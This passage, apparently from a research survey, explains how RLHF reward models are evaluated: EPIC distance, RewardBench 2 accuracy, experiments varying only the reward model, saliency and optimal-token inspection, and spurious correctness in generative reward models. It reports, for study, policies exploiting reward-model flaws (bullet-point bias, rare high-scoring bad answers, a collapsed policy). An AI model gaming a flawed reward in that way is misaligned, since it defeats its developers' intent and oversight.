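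EPIC distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two rewards is never more than the sum of their distances from a third. If two learned rewards are 0.4 apart, at least one of them must be 0.2 or more from the true reward, even if the true reward is unknown. In Tien and colleagues' results, the rewards learned from clean and faulty labels were 0.220 apart on the fitting data, so at least one had to be 0.110 or more from the true reward. Both were, at 0.165 and 0.136.

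The inequality also saves work when the true reward is expensive to evaluate, for instance when experts have to judge each case. Suppose researchers build one approximation and can show that it lies within 0.05 of the true reward. Any new reward at a distance of 0.10 from the approximation is then at most 0.15 from the true reward. The researchers still have to justify the 0.05, and they can't detect an error that their evaluators share by using labels from those same evaluators.

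Disagreement between rewards is stronger evidence that at least one is wrong than agreement is that they are right. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned with different methods or data, reasoning that a large group of similar rewards is more likely to be right. But rewards fitted to the same comparisons can share mistakes, as the members of an ensemble do.

It is unclear whether anyone had applied EPIC, DARD or STARC to a language model's reward model by October 2026. The experiments that tested these methods used small grids, random tasks and simulated robots. The calculation would be simple for a reward model that scores only finished answers, because potential shaping then adds the same constant to every score for a given prompt. The canonical form therefore subtracts each prompt's average score.

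For example, suppose one reward model scores two answers to one prompt 1 and 2, and two answers to another prompt 5 and 6. A second reward model scores the first pair 8 and 9, and the second pair 3 and 4. A policy only chooses between answers to the same prompt, and both models score the same answer higher in each pair. The raw scores still have a correlation of −0.90, which wrongly suggests that the models disagree about almost everything. Subtracting each prompt's average score leaves −0.5 and 0.5 for each pair under both models, so the distance is 0.

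EPIC ignores the scale of the scores, but scale matters under a KL penalty. Two reward models at distance 0 can still produce different policies unless engineers adjust β to the scale of each.

Coverage would probably be the greater obstacle, since a language model can write far more answers than any sample contains. The bad answer that appears once in a thousand, with a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 10, is a Mirage in text. Suppose the true rewards of the other answers vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The exact distance between the learned and true rewards is then 0.15. A sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of missing the bad answer, in which case the estimated distance is 0. Adding answers that a policy produces after some optimisation would make the bad answer much more likely to appear in the sample.

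## Accuracy tests and inspection of reward models

People who build language models usually test a reward model on pairs of answers where the better one is known, counting how often the model scores that answer higher. Some also examine which features its scores depend on. Like measures of the distance between rewards, these tests don't involve the optimiser, so a good result is only indirect evidence about the policy later trained on the scores.

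### How a benchmark measures accuracy

The simplest test keeps some of the human comparisons out of training and measures how often the finished reward model agrees with them. Disagreement between people limits the score. If 75% of people prefer the same answer in every pair, and each label comes from one person, even a perfect reward model will match only about 75% of the labels. An accuracy of 72% would be excellent on that data but poor on comparisons where everyone agrees. Held-out labels contain the same consistent errors as the training labels, so a reward model that has learned its labellers' preference for flattery will still pass.

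Public benchmarks therefore try to use answers whose quality someone can check. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, collected 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots, which keeps them separate from the tests that researchers use on finished policies. Language models wrote most of the answers:

| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model must recognise | How the researchers identified right answers |
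|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Errors of fact | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obedience to rules such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program checked the rule |
| Mathematics | 183 | Correct solutions | Majority vote, then a check by hand |
| Safety | 450 | When to comply and when to refuse | GPT-4o applied rubrics, then people checked |
| Focus | 495 | Answers that address the question | Altered prompts produced the wrong answers |
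| Ties | 102 | Several equally right answers | The researchers checked them by hand |

Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones. The reward model gets a point only if it scores the right answer above all three others, so random guessing scores 25%. This is stricter than a test on pairs, because a model that ranks each pair correctly 90% of the time, independently of the other pairs, would score only 0.9³ ≈ 73%.

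Part of the Ties score also depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. For "Name a colour of the rainbow", suppose a reward model gives red 5, green 2 and pink 1.5. Both right answers beat the wrong one, but the gap between red and green is much larger than the gap between green and pink. A policy trained on these scores would be pushed harder towards always saying "red" than towards preferring green to pink.

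The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as one Focus prompt. The best reward model that Malik and colleagues list averaged 84.1%, but it scored 98.4% on Focus and 66.3% on precise instructions. Someone who needs a policy to follow formatting rules would learn more from the precise instructions score than from the average.

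The ranking also depends on the choice of benchmark. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists results on the original RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which penalises reward models swayed by style. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the highest score on RewardBench, 93.8%, but scored 67.3% on RM-Bench. JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B scored lower on RewardBench, at 82.2%, but higher on RM-Bench, at 74.4%.

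A high score shows that the reward model ranks most of the benchmark's answers correctly. The model may still misrank rare answers, such as a bad answer that appears once in a thousand, or answers that only an optimised policy would write. A low score shows that the reward model disagrees with the labels, but the labels may be wrong, or the model may lack information it needs.

### Why accuracy can be a poor guide to the policy

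In 2023, Lambert and Calandra called the underlying problem *objective mismatch*. They took the term from model-based reinforcement learning, where a system learns to predict its environment and then plans with those predictions. A model that predicts most steps well can still lead to bad plans if it is wrong about the steps that matter for the task.

RLHF has three separate measures of success. Reward-model training maximises agreement with people's choices, policy training maximises the reward model's score, and the final evaluation uses something else, such as exam questions or users' votes. Improving one is not mathematically guaranteed to improve the others, though developers often assume it does. Lambert and Calandra recommend studying one link between these measures at a time while holding the rest of the process fixed.

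Accuracy counts all errors equally, but some are easier for an optimiser to exploit. Suppose two reward models each misrank 10 pairs out of 100, so both are 90% accurate. The first model's errors are on pairs of almost equal quality and have no pattern, while the second model's errors all favour answers with bullet points. A policy can put bullet points in every answer, so it can exploit the second model much more easily. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, and Razin and colleagues found that low reward variance can slow training even when the ranking is perfect.

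The right reward model may also depend on the policy. Malik and colleagues report that their benchmark's scores correlate strongly with the quality of best-of-n sampling and give a helpful signal for PPO. But they found that PPO can do much worse when the reward model and the policy don't descend from the same base model, so they warn against simply taking the highest-scoring reward model from the leaderboard.

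### Experiments that vary only the reward model

The most direct way to check a benchmark's value is to train the same policy with each of several reward models and compare the results with the reward models' benchmark scores. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Personalized RewardBench* with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They chose this small policy, which has half a billion parameters, so that any improvement would come mainly from the reward model.

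The benchmark contains pairs of good answers, and only one answer in each pair suits a particular user's wishes. The best reward model tested reached 75.9% accuracy in its best domain. The reward models normally had no information about the user, which may explain some of the errors. Adding the user's raw history to the input lowered accuracy, presumably because ordinary reward models never learn to use it.

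Ma and colleagues then used six reward models for best-of-16 sampling and PPO, and a larger language model judged the answers with the user's criteria in hand. They compared the benchmark's ranking of the reward models with the ranking of the resulting answers, using Spearman's correlation. For six models this is

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 35

where d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. The correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two earlier personalised benchmarks did worse, with at most 0.14.

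This evidence is too weak to support Ma and colleagues' description of their benchmark as a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. The correlation rests on six reward models, and a random ordering of six would reach a correlation of 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues point out that each accuracy comes from roughly a thousand pairs per domain, which makes the individual scores fairly precise but doesn't make up for the small number of models.

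Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used the same design for *generative reward models*, which write a critique of two answers before naming the better one. They trained four such models from Gemma3-12B in different ways. Each then supplied the reward for 100 steps of GRPO, always starting from the same Qwen3 policy with 4 billion parameters:

| Reward model's training | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Policy: following instructions (IFEval) | Policy: AlpacaEval 2 | Policy: Arena-Hard v2 |
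|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Rewarded for right verdicts only | 67.4 | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| RC-GRPO | 66.6 | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| RM-NLHF | 67.2 | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 70.3 | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

The most accurate reward model produced the best policy on all three tests, and the least accurate produced the worst. The two in between differ by only 0.2 points in accuracy, and which of them produced the better policy varies from test to test. Large differences in accuracy therefore predicted policy quality here, though four reward models can't establish a general rule. Three of the four also made the policy slightly worse at following instructions than it was before training, while improving its score on the two chat tests.

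Only the reward model changes between runs, so a difference between the final policies that is too large for chance must come from the reward models. The comparison doesn't show what is wrong with the worse reward model. Its ranking may be wrong, or its ranking may be right but its scores too noisy or too flat for the optimiser to make quick progress, as with Razin and colleagues' compressed reward. A researcher can distinguish these explanations with the two-policy test, by scoring both final policies with the reward model that trained the worse policy.

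Reward models may differ even when the policies trained with them perform about equally well. A policy that is small, such as the half-billion-parameter one, or trained only briefly may never produce the answers that the reward models score differently.

### What a learned reward responds to

Inspection means examining the reward function itself to find which features change its output. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, argue that this may be easier than inspecting a policy, because goals can be simpler than the behaviour that achieves them. For example, a passenger on the way to the airport can predict the destination without being able to predict the driver's turns.

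They examined rewards for small grid worlds and two Atari games. They didn't use human comparisons. Instead, they fitted each reward directly to the true reward's values on recorded runs of an expert, which should be an easier problem. They used saliency maps, as Tien and colleagues later did, and two other methods:

- *Occlusion maps* show how much the reward changes when the program blurs part of the image.
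- *Counterfactual inputs* are artificial situations that test a specific guess about how the reward works.

In one grid, an agent had to reach a goal in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the goal and 0 otherwise. The saliency map showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the image after each step. Since the agent hides the goal when it covers it, Michaud and colleagues guessed that the reward had become "0 if a goal is visible, otherwise 1". Artificial images supported the guess:

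| Image | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Agent reaches one of two goals | 1 | About 0 |
| Agent reaches one of many goals | 1 | Well below 0 |

Despite this apparently serious fault, a policy trained on the learned reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a grid with two goals. In that grid, the learned reward was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal still scored highest even though the values were wrong. Michaud and colleagues describe a different change that would be disastrous, in which the grid contains an object that removes every goal when the agent touches it. An agent maximising the learned reward would go straight to that object and get a true return of 0.

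In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward depended mainly on the score display at the edge of the screen. The reward model could detect a point from a change in the digits, without learning anything about the game. In Breakout, it tracked the ball instead, because the displayed score changes one step too late to be useful.

Removing the display made the learned Seaquest reward much noisier. Without the display, policies trained on the learned reward earned 540 points, compared with 934 for policies trained on the true reward. With the display, they earned 712 and 1,746 points respectively. The relative gap was therefore no larger without the display, even though the display was the most important feature.

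Michaud and colleagues explain that these methods treat every change in output alike, including harmless changes of scale. Swapping the values of the best and second-best states changes few numbers but may change the policy completely. The methods can therefore show that a reward depends on an irrelevant feature, but not that a policy trained on that reward will behave badly. Tien and colleagues' saliency maps were more conclusive because they explained failures already seen in trained policies.

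An inspection that finds no fault does not show that the reward model has none. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods "are not guaranteed to reveal problems" and could create a false sense of security. A saliency map shows only how the reward responds to small changes around the examples someone chose to inspect, and a counterfactual input tests only for a fault that someone thought of.

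### Searching for the best and worst answers

When answers are very short, a search can cover every possibility. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score single-token answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" It tested every token in each model's vocabulary, about 128,000 for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma, and sorted the tokens by score.

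The highest-scoring answers for one small reward model included "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder". Its lowest-scoring answers included words for murderers and rapists, but also "pathologist". Rankings differed considerably even between reward models from the same developer, so similar training doesn't make them interchangeable. The models also scored common tokens higher than human rankings of the same concepts would justify.

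Christian and colleagues found that reward models consistently undervalued references to some groups, including "Black people", "Jews" and "homosexuals". They suggest that training for harmlessness may be responsible. If hateful answers often mention these groups and labellers rightly reject those answers, a reward model could learn to penalise the names as well as the hatred. A policy trained on such a reward might avoid good answers about these groups.

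With the original question, the reward models distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones. A negatively worded question reversed this pattern, much as framing affects people's judgments.

This search always finds the one-word answer with the highest reward, so if that answer is bad, the reward must be at fault rather than the optimiser. The search does not show whether a policy would ever give that answer, which depends on the starting model and the KL penalty.

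The guarantee holds only for one-token answers. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers, too many to score one by one, so Christian and colleagues used a gradient-guided search for longer sequences. This search can miss the highest-scoring answer, so a harmless result could mean either that the reward is sound or that the search was too weak.

Other inspections change one feature at a time. Bharadwaj and colleagues change it in the answer, using rewritten pairs, while Fein and colleagues' work on length changes it inside the reward model. Both methods can confirm a suspected bias but cannot rule out biases nobody has thought to test.

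### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A generative reward model can choose the right answer for the wrong reason, so inspecting one may not be as easy as its written reasons make it seem. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user says that a presentation went terribly. One answer offers sympathy and practical advice in a bulleted list, and the other lectures the user on the physiology of anxiety. The reward model correctly chooses the first, but its only reason is that a list is easier to read. Lai and colleagues call this *spurious correctness*.

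To see whether it matters, they compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Gemini-3-Pro checked their stated reasons against reference reasons:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Right verdicts with wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B | Right verdicts with wrong reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, split into pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
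| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B were almost equally accurate. Lai and colleagues then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy on each model's verdicts. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained on Qwen3-14B's verdicts kept improving on tests of science, programming, instruction following and general questions, while the one trained on RRM-32B's verdicts collapsed. The rising learned reward rules out a simple failure of the optimiser, so if the tests reflect what people want, RRM-32B's reward was at fault.

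As with the bullet points earlier, a wrong reason can be harmless on a benchmark because no policy is exploiting it there.

Lai and colleagues propose counting a verdict as correct only if its reason is also correct. This lowers RRM-32B's score on HelpSteer3 from 74.7% to 30.6%. Across the reward models they compared, the stricter score correlated with the quality of the trained policies at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, while ordinary accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38.

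Much of the contrast comes from the one policy that collapsed, which ordinary accuracy did not predict. For the other six reward models, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Checking reasons still helps, but ordinary accuracy is more useful than the headline figures suggest.

Training a reward model only on whether its verdicts are correct can make its critiques worse. Li and colleagues point out that because there are only two possible verdicts, a worthless critique still leads to the right one about half the time, and training then reinforces that critique. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem is much less likely to reach the right answer by luck.

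Chen and colleagues measured this effect in a reward model that lists criteria, decides which answer is better on each, and then gives an overall verdict. Their own method, STEP-GRM, adds a second model that judges each criterion without knowing the overall verdict, and rewards the first model for agreeing with it. It also uses reference rubrics to teach the model which criteria to consider. The results on HelpSteer3 were:

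| Training | Overall verdict correct | Verdict on individual criteria correct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example evaluations | 72.8% | 58.6% |
| Then rewarded only for the overall verdict | 74.9% | 54.3% |
| Then trained with STEP-GRM | 76.7% | 65.8% |

When the model was rewarded only for its overall verdict, it got better at picking winners but worse at judging the criteria that supposedly justified its choice. A test of verdict accuracy alone would have shown only the improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model first picks a winner from superficial cues and then adjusts its individual judgments to match.

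Better reasons seem to produce better policies, but the evidence is limited. Lai and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter reward model by rewarding correct reasons as well as correct verdicts, and the resulting policy averaged 61.7 across eight tests, compared with 59.4 when they rewarded only verdicts. But before either kind of training, the same reward model gave better reasons than the verdict-only version and produced a slightly worse policy, at 59.1. Chen and colleagues also report good policies, but they used DPO and compared STEP-GRM with other groups' reward models, so their results don't isolate the effect of better reasons.

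The reference reasons are another weak point. Gemini-3-Pro wrote or compiled them for Lai and colleagues, then graded the reward models against them. When tested as a reward model, it had the lowest rate of wrong reasons, 1.7% on RewardBench 2, which may reflect real ability or only agreement with itself. A reason that differs from the reference also isn't always wrong, because there can be more than one good reason for preferring the same answer.

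Even a correct explanation doesn't prove that the verdict depended on it, because the model may have chosen the answer for its bullet points and then written something sensible about empathy. Editing the answers would be a better test. If the verdict depends on empathy, removing the bullet points shouldn't change it, but removing the sympathy should.
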